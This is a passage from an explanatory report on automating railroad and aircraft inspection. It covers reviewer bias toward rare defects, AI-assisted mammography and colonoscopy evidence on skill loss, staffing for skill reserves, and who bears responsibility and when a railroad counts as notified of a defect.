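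The benefit was narrow, though. When people had to look for both a T and an O, their detection of each letter improved according to how often that letter appeared in the test displays. Eye tracking showed that their attention went to shapes resembling the common test target. They did not inspect more of each display. A railroad that tests its reviewers only with missing rail clips may therefore improve their detection of missing clips but not of other defects. The test images should cover every type of defect on the railroad's list, with extra examples of the rare, dangerous ones.

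The number of test images matters too. That experiment raised the share of displays with a target from 10% to 25%. Raising the share among the 20,093 flags to 25% would take about 6,600 test images and 46 hours. About 310 images would take two hours but raise the share only to 2%. That many images is plenty for measuring how well reviewers perform, but may be too few to change what they expect to see. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that inserting known cases did not help readers find more cancers than double reading did, so an organization with two readers shouldn't replace one of them with test images.

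Caruso and colleagues found that the bias toward answering "nothing there" was larger in experiments that gave people feedback after every image. When targets are rare, nearly all of that feedback confirms that nothing was there. A screen that confirms each correct dismissal would probably make reviewers worse. They should instead hear about the defects they missed, including any that field inspectors later find where they had dismissed a flag.

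Some researchers have reduced the bias by giving people feedback that exaggerated how many targets they had missed. An employer shouldn't copy this, because reviewers who discovered the deception would have good reason to distrust all later feedback. Showing reviewers their real misses on test images can have some of the same effect without deception.

The case for requiring reviewers to give a reason when they dismiss a finding comes mainly from accidents such as the United engine failure near Honolulu, where inspectors twice attributed a sign of a crack to the paint. A screen showing the earlier image and the reason for dismissing it might have prevented the second mistake.

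Asking reviewers 20,000 times why they dismissed a flag would be a mistake, because they would soon pick "stain" from the menu without thinking. Users of AI agents similarly stop paying attention to the actions they approve, which Mitchell and colleagues call "approval fatigue". It makes more sense to require a written reason only when the score is very high or the machine has flagged the same place before. Those dismissals could also require a second person's agreement.

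### The Swedish mammography trial

A large Swedish trial shows that radiologists can find more cancers with AI than without it. Gommers and colleagues reported the full results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to two groups. In one, two radiologists read each woman's mammograms without AI. In the other, software scored the mammograms for risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read most of the mammograms, and two read those with the highest scores.

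Screening with AI detected 80.5% of the cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and false alarms did not increase. Interim results had shown that the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%.

The trial is weaker evidence that AI prevents harm from missed cancers. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, but chance could explain the difference. Some of the extra cancers found at screening may also have been growing too slowly to cause trouble for years. Inspection has a similar problem when a machine finds many small defects that routine maintenance would have fixed anyway.

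An inspection program could likewise give more attention to images with higher scores. In the earlier example, 5,086 images score above the stricter threshold in the 0.5% row, including 87 of the real defects. Two people could separately read each of these images, while one person reads the other 15,007 flagged images, which contain eight more defects.

| Reading plan | Reading time | Defects found out of 100 |
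|---|---|---|
| One reader for every flag | 140 hours | 67 |
| Two readers for high scores, one for the rest | 175 hours | 85 |
| Two readers for every flag | 279 hours | 86 |

The table assumes that each reader finds 70% of the flagged defects, that the two readers' misses are independent, and that a defect counts as found if either reader reports it. If the readers tend to miss the same defects, the second reader will add less. Even so, a second reader will find far more additional defects per hour by reviewing the high-scoring items than by reviewing the rest.

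The Swedish results do not justify leaving images unread, because at least one radiologist read every woman's mammograms, whatever the software's score. In the inspection example, nobody looks at about 980,000 images, including those with the five defects the machine misses.

The trial also had a better way to discover misses. Most cancers that screening overlooks eventually cause symptoms, and the researchers could count those that appeared before the next screening. A crack that everyone misses may stay hidden for years, or a maintenance crew may replace the part without recording the crack. Cancer is also far more common among screened women, at three or four per 1,000 in North America, than defects are in the example, at one per 10,000 images. A clinic takes mammograms from standard angles under controlled conditions, while a railroad's cameras operate in mud, snow and low sun.

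### Between the machine, the desk and the track

A reviewer can recognize a defect and still fail to get it repaired. In *Reducing Hazards Associated with Visual and Automation-Aided Track Inspections*, France, Melnik and colleagues (2021) at the US Department of Transportation's Volpe research center examined how this might happen. They visited three passenger railroads that used track inspectors, some aided by geometry measurement.

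The team used systems-theoretic process analysis, in which analysts diagram everyone and everything involved, list each action, and ask how it could lead to danger. For example, an office analyst may dismiss a real defect as a false alarm, so the team asked what could cause that and what would make it less likely. They did not estimate how often any of these failures happens. They studied track geometry measurement, not AI vision, but many of the same people would handle a flag from an AI vision system.

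On an unstaffed system, equipment on an ordinary train sends its measurements to a server, where software filters out readings that look false. An analyst in an office reviews the rest and sends possible defects to a track supervisor, who assigns a field inspector to check them. If the defect is real, the inspector can repair it or call the dispatcher to slow or stop the trains. The table shows some of the failures the team identified and the remedies it recommended.

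| Handover | What can go wrong | Recommended remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Machine to office analyst | A failed sensor looks like good track, or the filter removes a real defect | Show clearly where there is no data, and keep the original readings |
| Analyst to supervisor | The analyst is away or sends the wrong file | Train a backup, put the date and place in file names, and both phone and email about severe defects |
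| Supervisor to field inspector | The location is wrong or the instructions are unclear | Send coordinates, landmarks or a map, and have the inspector repeat the assignment back |
| Inspector to dispatcher | Nobody places the speed restriction, or the dispatcher doesn't answer | Decide in advance who calls, and provide another way to get through |
| Field back to office | The analyst never learns what the machine missed | Have supervisors report geometry defects that only the inspectors found |

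Some of these failures had already happened. The team heard of geometry cars whose satellite positioning was wrong, which sent inspectors to the wrong places. An inspector who finds sound track there may report a false alarm, and the analyst may then trust the machine less.

The office analyst also has less information than operators on a staffed geometry car, who can feel rough track and look out of the window to see where they are. France and colleagues recommend that analysts ride with inspectors to learn the territory. Similarly, a reviewer of AI vision results who has seen how water stains form under a particular bridge should be better at telling a stain from a crack.

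Field inspectors may overlook a real defect if most of the machine's earlier reports were false, or if they trust the machine to have found everything important. The team suggests sometimes sending a different person with "fresh eyes". It also recommends having a plan for defects that appear only under a train's weight, such as another measurement run or a later visit.

The railroads the team visited generally did not restrict trains until someone had checked the machine's finding on site. That avoids needless delays, but trains may keep running over a real defect while the message passes from analyst to supervisor to inspector. Under the US waiver, protection starts as soon as the desk reviewer accepts a severe defect, which is safer. But this rule gives more weight to the reviewer's decision to dismiss a reading, because a dismissed reading triggers no protection.

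Phoning and emailing about every minor defect would overwhelm the supervisor, so the team recommends doing both only for serious ones. The system should send an urgent warning to a second person if the first doesn't acknowledge it, to avoid depending on one person as the railroad did at East Palestine.

One inspector told the researchers about pressure from a supervisor not to report more problems than the railroad had the resources to fix. A desk reviewer could face the same pressure, since every confirmed flag creates work for somebody else. Before lowering the machine's threshold, a manager should therefore check that there are enough inspectors to verify the extra findings and enough crews to repair the confirmed defects.

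## Keeping inspectors skilled when they inspect less

People must be able to recognize a defect to review a machine's findings, check them on site and take over when the machine breaks down. Most people with this skill learned it by doing routine inspections, the work that automation removes.

An organization whose people inspect less can lose detection skill, local knowledge and its supply of new inspectors. Detection skill is the practiced ability to search a structure and judge what is wrong with it, and it can fade in people who still hold the job. Local knowledge is specific to one stretch of track or one bridge. Inspectors told France and colleagues that they need to know which places on their territory tend to develop defects, what crews have repaired there, and where dispatchers are likely to let them onto the track. An excellent inspector from another district starts without this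 knowledge. The organization can go years without gaining new inspectors before anyone notices, because the experienced ones are still there.

Nobody appears to have tested the same inspectors' unaided detection before and after a cut in inspections. France and colleagues predicted that without regular practice even experienced inspectors "would become somewhat deskilled" and new ones might never become good enough, but they measured neither effect. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, treat evidence from medicine as the closest available and cite no study of inspectors.

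### Colonoscopy with and without AI

During a colonoscopy, a doctor searches live video of the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can help by drawing a box around anything suspicious.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined four Polish clinics that began using AI in colonoscopies in late 2021. After that, the AI was on or off depending on the date, so the same doctors still did some colonoscopies without it. The study compared 795 unaided colonoscopies from the three months before the change with 648 from the three months after. The share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had about 28 years of experience on average. If the drop reflects a real loss of skill, it happened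 within a few months, despite the doctors' long experience.

Nobody knows how many of the patients had adenomas, so the 28.4% does not show what share of those patients the doctors identified. A change in the patients could lower the figure even if the doctors were as good as before. The later patients were slightly younger, which makes adenomas less likely, but more of them were men, which makes adenomas more likely. Adjusting for age and sex did not remove the fall. However, the reason for the colonoscopy was unknown in more than a third of cases, so the two groups could have differed in other ways. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, adds seasonal variation and longer-term trends as possible explanations. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change, but the doctors found only about 90 in total.

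Brumfiel (2025) reported for NPR that Romańczyk believes the drop is real but concedes that the researchers could not control many variables. In a later reply to critics, the researchers called their work "hypothesis-generating".

Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) criticized the study in a letter of the same title, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. They argued that doctors may simply be moving their effort elsewhere. A doctor who trusts the AI to watch every frame might spend more time exposing hidden parts of the bowel. They considered this harmless so long as hospitals preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is off or wrong, and recommended scheduled practice without AI and separate measurements of how doctors perform with and without it. Levartovsky and Kopylov, in a letter published alongside it, were more worried.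 They cited an eye-tracking study in which doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when AI was on, which suggests that they were waiting for the AI to mark something.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a larger Norwegian trial, found no lasting loss of skill. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and measured the share in which the doctor found a polyp at least five millimeters across. For the six experienced doctors, the share was 28.3% before AI and 27.2% afterward. For the seven less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% afterward. That final share was not clearly different from the starting one after the researchers adjusted for differences between patients.

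This does not refute the Polish result. The margin of error for the experienced doctors includes a fall to about 23%. These doctors also found no more polyps with the AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it much. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using the AI altogether when the researchers tested them, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may wear off once doctors stop using the AI. If so, the Polish figures are the better guide to how inspectors will perform in the first days after an inspection machine fails, and the Norwegian figures to how they will perform some weeks later.

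Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which doctors' unaided detection did not decline after AI was introduced. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called that result reassuring. But doctors may improve over three years anyway, which could hide a loss of skill.

None of these studies tested what happens when people do less of the work, because the doctors still performed every colonoscopy themselves. A track inspector who makes half as many visits gets less practice, which could make the loss of skill larger. But that inspector still searches the track without a machine marking possible defects, so has less reason to start relying on one.

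### Airline pilots and unused skills

Pilots are a better guide to what happens when people do a task less often, since autopilots took over much of the flying they once did by hand. Gan and Gan summarize several studies. In simulator tests by Ebbatson and colleagues (2010), airline pilots' handling of the aircraft was related to how much they had flown recently. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) had 126 randomly chosen airline pilots fly a landing approach by hand, and found that recent practice predicted performance better than total flying experience did. These studies do not prove that practice made the difference, because pilots who fly by hand more often may also differ in other ways.

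Casner and colleagues (2014) found that pilots who relied on automation kept their physical control of the aircraft better than the thinking skills that manual flight requires. A 1998 review by Arthur and colleagues similarly found that unused skills faded faster when the task depended on thought or accuracy than when it was physical. Inspection is mostly searching and judging, so an inspector would probably remember how to use a track gauge long after losing the ability to spot a doubtful fastening. How long that takes is unknown and can't be inferred from data on pilots.

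### Why a better machine makes practice look less worthwhile

Bainbridge warned that automation removes the practice people need in order to take over from it. Gan and Gan, an economist and an AI safety researcher, explained why a sensible organization might let this happen, even when it knows skills fade and pays for every error it misses.

Their model measures how well a person and a machine together can tell a defect from sound material. The measure, d′ ("d-prime"), is high when the detection rate is high and false alarms are rare:

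d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve. The Federal Railroad Administration used the same theory to score inspectors and geometry systems in its 2017 field test. In the model, independent sources of evidence add up once d′ is squared:

d′² = 0.25 + human skill + machine

The 0.25 is what someone without special training could detect. The machine adds 2.25 if it is weak, 16 if it is strong, and nothing if it has failed. The false alarm rate stays at 5%.

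Suppose training raises human skill from 2 to 3. With the machine out of action, detection rises from 44% to 56%, a gain of 12 percentage points. The gain is about 7.5 points with the weak machine working and about 0.1 points with the strong machine working, because the strong machine already finds nearly everything. The training costs the same in each case, so the organization with the strong machine buys less of it.

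Gan and Gan then let three organizations, identical except for their machines, choose how much practice and training to pay for. The table shows what happens when the machine fails after working for a long time.

| | Weak machine | Middling machine | Strong machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine work kept for practice | 100% | 31% | None |
| Detection while the machine works | 86.8% | 91.1% | 99.3% |
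| Detection when it first fails | 75.0% | 50.0% | 21.5% |
| One period later | 75.6% | 56.7% | 36.2% |
| Ten periods later | 77.8% | 74.6% | 71.5% |

The strong machine is still a reasonable choice, because over the long run, including failures, the organization using it misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for the one with the weak machine. But its staff are barely better than untrained people on the day the machine stops, and they need several periods of retraining to recover.

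These percentages illustrate the mechanism and are not estimates for any real organization. Gan and Gan assumed that people lose 15% of their skill each period, that the machine is out of service a fifth of the time, and that everyone knows when it has failed. An unnoticed failure would be worse, because nobody would start retraining. They also assumed that human skill and the machine supply the same kind of evidence, so one can replace the other. This fits AI vision reasonably well when it looks for the same missing bolts as an inspector. It fits track geometry lasers much less well, because a better laser still can't find a rotten tie and so gives a railroad no good reason to place less value on an inspector's skill at finding one.

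Keeping people ready need not cancel out the machine's benefit. When Gan and Gan required the organization with the strong machine to be able to detect at least half of all errors during any failure, its costs rose by about 15% but were still about a third lower than those of the organization with the middling machine. The organization would not choose this on cost alone, so something else has to require it. Organizations have more reason to skimp when other people bear most of the harm. An organization with the middling machine that pays for only 30% of the damage detects 23% of errors when the machine first fails, instead of 50%.

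### How much skill to hold in reserve

Retraining people after the machine fails does not protect anyone until the training takes effect. Gan and Gan show how much extra skill an organization needs to cover that delay.

Suppose it needs a skill level of 1, people keep 90% of their skill from one period to the next, and new training first helps four periods after the failure. An organization that starts at exactly 1 will fall to 0.90, then 0.81, then 0.729 before help arrives. To still have 1 at the last of those points, it has to start with

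1 ÷ 0.9³ = 1.372

The 10% loss and the four periods are invented. The calculation also assumes that no trainees are about to finish, that nobody can borrow qualified people, and that inspecting by hand during the failure does not restore skills. The last assumption is probably too pessimistic, because inspectors would be practicing every day. The reserve would be smaller if any of these assumptions were wrong, or if the machine returned to service sooner.

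The 1.372 is in the model's units of skill, so it does not mean that inspectors must find 37% more defects. If the organization must always detect at least 50% of defects at a 5% false alarm rate, it needs inspectors who can detect about 60% on the day the machine fails.

A manager can also catch more problems in the meantime by accepting more false alarms. In the model, letting the false alarm rate rise from 5% to 20% immediately increases the least prepared organization's detection rate from 21.5% to 50.6%. On a railroad, this would mean telling inspectors to report anything doubtful and accepting more slow orders until the machine is working again.

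### Setting a minimum of unaided inspections

Some regulators already require people to practice. The table compares two US rules, as Gan and Gan describe them, with a possible rule for track inspectors.

| | Nuclear reactor operators | Airline pilots | Possible rule for track inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum practice | Seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts a quarter | Three takeoffs and landings in 90 days on that type of aircraft | 12 days of unaided inspection a quarter |
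| After falling short | 40 hours of supervised shift work | May not serve on that type | Supervised inspections before working alone |
| Rare events | Yearly practice of specified emergencies, on a simulator where needed | Not part of this rule | Yearly blind test on seeded defects |

The reactor rule is the better model for inspection. A pilot who makes three landings practices the whole skill three times, but an inspector could spend three days on good track without seeing a serious defect. Reactor emergencies are also rare, so the rule requires operators to practice handling them as well as work ordinary shifts. Operators also take an operating test every year.

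No research supports 12 days in particular. That is about one day a week, which seems a reasonable starting point, and the organization should change it if test results show that people need more days or can manage with fewer.

The organization has to record inspectors' practice as well as require it. In 2013, the Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often. Three years later, government auditors found that the agency could not easily determine how often they did. US track inspectors must have a minimum amount of experience or training, and railroads must keep records of who is qualified, according to the Federal Railroad Administration's *How does a person become qualified to inspect railroad track*. A record that someone qualified in 2015 does not show whether they have inspected any track this year.

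In unaided practice, the inspector should not see the machine's findings until the inspection is over. Comparing their findings afterward gives the inspector feedback and gives the organization an estimate of what the inspector and the machine both missed.

### Testing people without the machine

Only a test can show whether the practice is working. Once or twice a year, each inspector could examine a closed siding or retired structure that contains planted defects and some sound items that look defective, without being told how many defects there are or where. People who review images need a separate test, using images without the machine's marks, because skill at one inspection task may not carry over to another.

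An inspector who finds 70% of such defects on average could easily find anywhere from five to 11 out of 12 in a single test, so one person's score is useful for coaching but not as a basis for discipline. Pooling results makes a decline easier to detect. If 13 inspectors each search for 12 defects a year, the organization has 156 results, enough for a good chance of noticing a fall from 70% to 55%. Detecting a six-point fall, like the one in Poland, would take roughly 960 results a year.

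Gan and Gan similarly conclude that their own test, with 100 errors and 100 sound cases, can distinguish a well-prepared team from a poorly prepared one but cannot detect the loss of skill in their model organization over a single period. A manager should therefore not wait for a statistically clear decline before restoring practice, because the loss would be large by then.

### Rotation and apprenticeships

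Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating people who oversee AI agents to protect their attention, and giving them work that preserves their expertise. For inspection, the obvious rotation is between the field and the review desk. Field inspectors who spend one week in four reviewing images will know what the cameras cannot see, and time in the field will remind image reviewers what a loose fastening feels like.

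Rotating inspectors between territories is more complicated, because each move loses local knowledge. The supervisor at Audenshaw lacked that knowledge because he or she was new to the bridge. But at Memphis, an inspector who kept returning to the same spans still missed the crack. Giving every stretch of track a regular inspector and a second who visits less often would preserve local knowledge and add someone who has not grown used to the place. France and colleagues recommend considering a requalification check or brief refresher training before sending people to territory they have not worked recently.

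New inspectors are the hardest group to protect. Some of the railroads that France and colleagues visited had lost many experienced people to retirement. Some trainers had little inspection experience, and mentors often had no training in how to teach. Under some labor agreements, inspectors changed jobs so often that they never got to know a territory. The researchers recommend choosing mentors formally, paying them more while they teach, and sending trainees out on foot and by truck, in bad weather and at different times of day. Experienced inspectors said they could find some defects under snow, or feel them through the truck at night, which trainees can't learn to do in a classroom.

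An apprenticeship also needs a standard for deciding when a trainee is ready. The Federal Railroad Administration (2019) publishes an example of on-the-job training standards that lists each task, the tools and conditions for it, and the time, completeness or accuracy the trainee must achieve. A railroad could add a seeded test so that nobody qualifies just by completing enough days.

Keeping trainees away from AI altogether would probably be a mistake. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI did better in later colonoscopies than those who had trained without it, although the study covered only six doctors. A trainee inspector could search a stretch of track and write down every finding before looking at what the machine found. The trainee would still practise searching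 and could also learn from the machine's results.

### A staffing example for one district

In this invented example, a district has 600 miles of track, divided into 20 sections of 30 miles, and an inspector can cover one section in a day. Each inspector has four days a week for this work and one for other duties. About 15% of staff are away at any time. The railroad cuts visual inspections of each section from two a week to one, and checking the machine's findings adds four days of work a week.

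| | Two inspections a week | One inspection a week | Full inspection resumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspecting track, days of work a week | 40 | 20 | 40 |
| Checking machine findings, days of work a week | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Inspectors needed | 10 | 6 | 11 |
| Qualified people, allowing for absences | 12 | 8 | 13 |

To resume full inspection, the district needs 13 qualified people, one more than it had before automation, because somebody still has to check the machine's findings. A manager looking only at the middle column would keep eight. The other five can do different jobs most of the time, as long as they stay in practice.

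There is enough work to keep all 13 inspectors in practice. Inspecting each section once a week takes 260 days per quarter. Each of the five substitutes could take four sections and inspect each one three times a quarter, which would take 12 days. That would use 60 of the 260 days and leave 25 for each of the eight regular inspectors. At least two people would then have inspected every section in the past three months.

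This arrangement would not have worked under the railroads' original request for two inspections a month. The district would have had only 120 inspection days per quarter, while 13 people would have needed 156 to meet the minimum. The railroad would have had to schedule 36 extra days solely for practice or accept that some of its people were no longer ready.

If a tenth of the qualified people leave each year, the district loses one or two. If training takes a year and a third of trainees drop out, the district has to start about two trainees every year to replace them. With none in training, it needs 15 qualified people at the start of the year to be sure of having 13 at the end. Gan and Gan's reserve is calculated the same way, but for skill instead of people.

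Under the US waiver, a railroad could need these people overnight, because a group of lines found to be over the limit on Saturday goes back to full inspection on Sunday. A large group is less likely to exceed the limit, but much harder to deal with if it does. At the pace in this example, doubling the inspections across CSX's single group of 4,516 miles would take about 150 extra days of work a week, or 38 more inspectors before allowing for absences. Even if CSX is unlikely to exceed the limits, it needs a plan for finding those inspectors.

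It would be safer to draw some substitutes from the review desk and the mentors than to take them all from maintenance crews. France and colleagues note that qualified inspectors can also work as maintenance foremen, so those crews are a natural place to keep substitutes. But the waiver brings back full inspection when the track has too many geometry defects, which is also when the crews are busiest with repairs.

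Returning to full inspection also requires enough trucks and track time. In the example, about nine inspection trucks would be on the track each working day instead of five, and a railroad that had sold its spare trucks could not replace them by Sunday. Inspectors would also need nearly twice as much time on the track, and some already struggle to get enough from dispatchers. A yearly drill, in which the district goes back to two inspections for one week at short notice, would reveal such problems before a real return to full inspection.

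### Whether simulation can replace routine practice

Simulation is attractive because routine inspection is an inefficient way to learn about rare defects. The Purdue test frame presented each inspector with 70 cracks in about four hours, probably more than most of them had seen in their careers. During simulation, a trainer can also tell inspectors immediately what they missed. Gan and Gan cite a review by McGaghie and colleagues (2011), which found that medical simulation combined with deliberate practice taught specific skills better than traditional clinical training.

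Simulation probably prepares inspectors for rare defects better than routine work does, but the case for replacing all routine work with it is much weaker. Artificial defects may not look like real ones, and a simulator cannot teach inspectors what has changed on their own stretch of track since last month. Nuclear plant operators have some of the strongest reasons to practice on simulators, yet they must still work real shifts to keep their licenses active.

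A railroad that believes simulation is enough could test the idea. Gan and Gan propose introducing a machine to teams in random order and testing their unaided detection before and after. They also suggest giving some randomly chosen teams extra training to see whether it prevents a decline. A railroad with several districts could produce the first direct evidence on inspectors themselves by comparing those who replace lost visits with simulator sessions to those who keep a minimum number of real visits.

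### Moving inspectors to switches and other high-risk places

Railroads argue that inspectors who make fewer routine patrols can spend more time at switches and trouble spots. This could improve their skills, because an inspector who examines more switches should get better at it. France and colleagues describe a similar future in which automated measurements help direct inspectors to the track that most needs attention. Van de Sande and colleagues consider this kind of shift in effort harmless if the organization protects the skills it still needs.

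One of those skills is searching ordinary track where nobody expects a problem. An inspector who goes only to known trouble spots practices judging defects but gets much less practice finding them, and most errors in the Sandia trial occurred during searching. If the machine stops working, the inspector will have to search everywhere again. The practice minimum should therefore include plain track, and the blind tests should include defects in unremarkable places.

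The railroad also has to spend the freed time on inspecting switches. In the district example, the weekly workload falls by 16 days, but if the five substitutes spend that time on maintenance, very little of it goes to closer inspection. The railroad should record the hours people spend inspecting switches before and after the cut, and test whether they find more of the seeded defects there. If the hours have not risen, the railroad has saved labor but has not moved its inspectors to where it said they were needed.

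## Deciding who answers for an inspection

When an inspector walks a stretch of track and signs the record, everyone knows who inspected it. Automated inspection divides the same job among a software supplier, a data reviewer, a field inspector and several managers, who may work for different companies. If a train derails because of a defect that a camera photographed, each can say that someone else was supposed to catch it.

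### What the inspector's signature meant

Under the US track rules, a railroad designates in writing the people it considers qualified to inspect. An inspector who finds a defect has to act immediately, for example by repairing it or arranging a slow order. The inspector also signs a record the same day, listing each defect and what they did about it. The same person has therefore seen the track, knows what is wrong with it and can slow the trains.

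Signing for an inspection does not make the inspector financially liable for a mistake. An inspector who honestly misses a crack may lose their job, but the railroad pays for the derailment. The track's owner is responsible for repairs and must act once it "knows or has notice" of a defect. FRA can fine a railroad for breaking the track rules, but an individual only for a willful violation.

US airlines have a similar arrangement. They can't fly an aircraft after maintenance until an authorized mechanic or repairman signs a release or a log entry. That person certifies, among other things, that no known condition makes the aircraft unfit to fly. The airline remains primarily responsible for the aircraft's condition, even if it hired another company to do the work.

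### Following one crack through an automated inspection

Suppose a railroad's cameras photograph a cracked joint bar. In March the AI vision system flags the crack with a low score, and a reviewer dismisses it as a shadow. In April the system flags it again, and a different reviewer asks for a field check. The field inspector receives the wrong milepost, finds a sound bar there and reports a false alarm, so the maintenance manager closes the case. In June the bar breaks and a train derails.

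The table shows how things would stand in the US.

| | What they knew | What they could have done | Likely liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Its software gives cracks in shade low scores | Warn the railroad or improve the software | Claims for a faulty product or breach of contract |
| Data reviewer | Saw the crack but took it for a shadow | Ask for a field check in March | Possible discipline; a fine only if willful |
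| Field inspector | Saw a sound bar in the wrong place | Compare the place with the photograph | Possible discipline; a fine only if willful |
| Maintenance manager | Two flags at one place and a failed check | Order another check or a slow order | Possible discipline; a fine only if willful |
| Railroad | All of this except perhaps the supplier's tests | Fix the location data, staffing and threshold | Fines and damages |
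| Regulator | Only what the railroad reported | Inspect the track or demand records | Usually none |

The maintenance manager had the best chance of stopping the accident, because nobody else could see both flags and the failed check. But only the railroad could have corrected most of these weaknesses, which is a good reason for the law to hold it responsible.

The supplier's share of the responsibility depends heavily on the contract. A railroad that buys a system without asking how often it misses each type of defect has little ground for complaint later. The contract should require the supplier to disclose those figures, along with any known weaknesses and every change to the software. In the EU, a 2024 directive treats software as a product, so people injured by a defective system can claim from its maker without proving negligence. It covers products that go on the market after December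 9, 2026.

Injured people can rarely sue the regulator. In 1984 the US Supreme Court blocked claims against the government over the FAA's spot checks of an airliner design, ruling that the agency was entitled to decide how much to check.

### When a railroad counts as notified

Under the track waiver, a railroad must protect trains from a severe geometry defect "upon notification" and from any other geometry defect within 24 hours of notification. FRA defines notification as when someone "trained and qualified by the railroad" reviews and validates the data. These deadlines therefore run from the review, however long ago the machine measured the track.

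Railroads have a good reason to wait for a person, because slowing trains for every false reading would cause many needless delays. But the wait can be long. In the invented example below, a machine measures two defects at 6 a.m. on Monday, on a line with one train an hour.

| | Trains over a severe defect before protection | Trains over another geometry defect before protection |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector finds it at 6 a.m. Monday | None | None |
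| Reviewer validates the data at noon on Monday | 6 | Up to 30 |
| Reviewer validates the data at 9 a.m. on Thursday | 75 | Up to 99 |

The railroad would meet the 24-hour deadline in every row. The only safeguard against the case in the last row is a sentence requiring the railroad to review the data "promptly and without unreasonable delay that might pose a heightened safety risk."

That sentence would let FRA act against a railroad that left data unread for weeks, but it is weak protection in the meantime. It sets no limit in hours, and it makes the acceptable delay depend on the risk, which nobody can judge until someone has looked at the data. The monthly reports must give the date of each machine run but not the time of the review, so FRA won't see a delay unless it uses its power to ask for more records.

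Unrejected readings count as defects, so a railroad that wants to keep false ones out of its defect rates has to review them by the Saturday deadline for calculating those rates. That allows nearly a week after a Sunday run. Because unrejected readings count, a reading can enter the railroad's statistics as a defect before the railroad has been notified of it.

FRA limited the wait after notification to 24 hours, rather than the 72 hours the railroads wanted. Senators had objected in a letter published by Senator Gillibrand's office (2025) that 72 hours would leave a safety problem in place for up to three days. Even with the 24-hour limit, a slow review could still extend the delay to three days.

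The definition applies only "for purposes of Condition 8", the part of the waiver about response times. It doesn't determine when a railroad has notice of a defect under the ordinary track rules or in a lawsuit. After a derailment, injured passengers could argue that a measurement stored on the railroad's server for three days counted as notice. The railroad would reply that it had met FRA's deadline. It is hard to predict which argument would win.

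A firm time limit should be practical. Jefferies told the Senate that BNSF's locomotive-mounted lasers send measurements to the company, which analyzes them in real time. With a system like that, a long delay would probably mean the railroad had too few reviewers. FRA could require railroads to report when they measured, reviewed and protected each defect. It could also require a temporary slow order on any severe reading that nobody had reviewed within, say, two hours. False readings would then slow some trains, which would give the railroad a reason to hire enough reviewers.

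Congress has considered a stricter rule, *Amendment Offered by Ms. Titus of Nevada* (Titus, 2026), which would require railroads to correct a defect or protect trains from it "immediately upon detection", whatever method detected it. The amendment doesn't specify whether an unreviewed reading counts as detection. If it does, railroads would have to slow trains for every false reading; otherwise, the amendment would leave the same gap as the waiver.

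The House Transportation Committee voted 35 to 31 in May to add the amendment to a larger transportation bill (Roll Call, 2026). The amendment is not law. Davis wrote in November, in *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027* (2026), that the full House had never voted on the bill and probably wouldn't before January. Rick Larsen, who voted against the amendment to honor a deal between the committee's leaders, is due to become the committee's chairman that month and wants to start from the same bill.

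### Who decides what to fix first

Besides objecting to the delay, the track workers' union, BMWED, argued in its June letter to Congress that inspectors constantly decide what needs immediate attention and what can wait, using what they know about the traffic, recent weather and the history of the place. A machine only produces data. Managers and engineers then decide which readings to deal with first and which defects to leave in service, so people in an office set the priorities instead of the inspector on the track.

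The railroads have not answered this directly, but Jefferies had presented their side to the Senate the day before. He said track inspectors at Union Pacific use the machine's findings and precise coordinates to set repair priorities themselves. The company can also predict months ahead where track will need work, which no inspector can do by eye. Norfolk Southern told the Altoona Mirror that the technology helps it find hazards a routine visual inspection might miss.

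Jefferies's own examples partly support the union, though. Norfolk Southern photographs passing railcars at 11 trackside portals, and experts at its operations center decide which of the AI's alerts need attention. That may well be a better way to find a cracked wheel, but it moves the decision away from the inspectors in the yard.

The union's objection matters most for conditions that are still within the legal limits. Once a reviewer validates a geometry defect, the waiver sets how soon the railroad must respond. No such rule covers a spot that is getting worse but is still legal, or three minor faults that are dangerous together. An inspector on site might slow the trains, while a manager looking at a list might see only three low-priority items. A railroad could keep some of the inspector's judgment by letting the local inspector raise the priority of any item, and by requiring a manager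 who lowers one to sign for the change.

Managers also had plenty of influence under the old system, because they controlled the repair crews and the budget. But an inspector who found a dangerous defect could protect trains before a manager had any say.

### Who may release an aircraft after a drone inspection

Drone inspection has not changed who releases an aircraft. In the US, an authorized mechanic or repairman still signs the release. In the EU, authorized certifying staff sign it on behalf of the maintenance organization. Both certify that they know of no problem that would endanger the flight. Neither the US nor the EU requires the signer to have looked at every part of the aircraft, because signers can rely on colleagues' signed work.

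Software makes that reliance more awkward. If AI discards a photograph of a lightning burn, nobody at the airline knows about the burn, so the person who signs can truthfully say they know of no problem even though the aircraft may be damaged. The airline would be responsible for the aircraft's condition, but nobody who signed anything would have decided to ignore the photograph.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed rules for AI that bear on this. In November 2025 it published NPA 2025-07, a "notice of proposed amendment" with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, and in June 2026 it published a draft of the third version of its guidance. EASA (2026), a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, still described both as proposals in September 2026.

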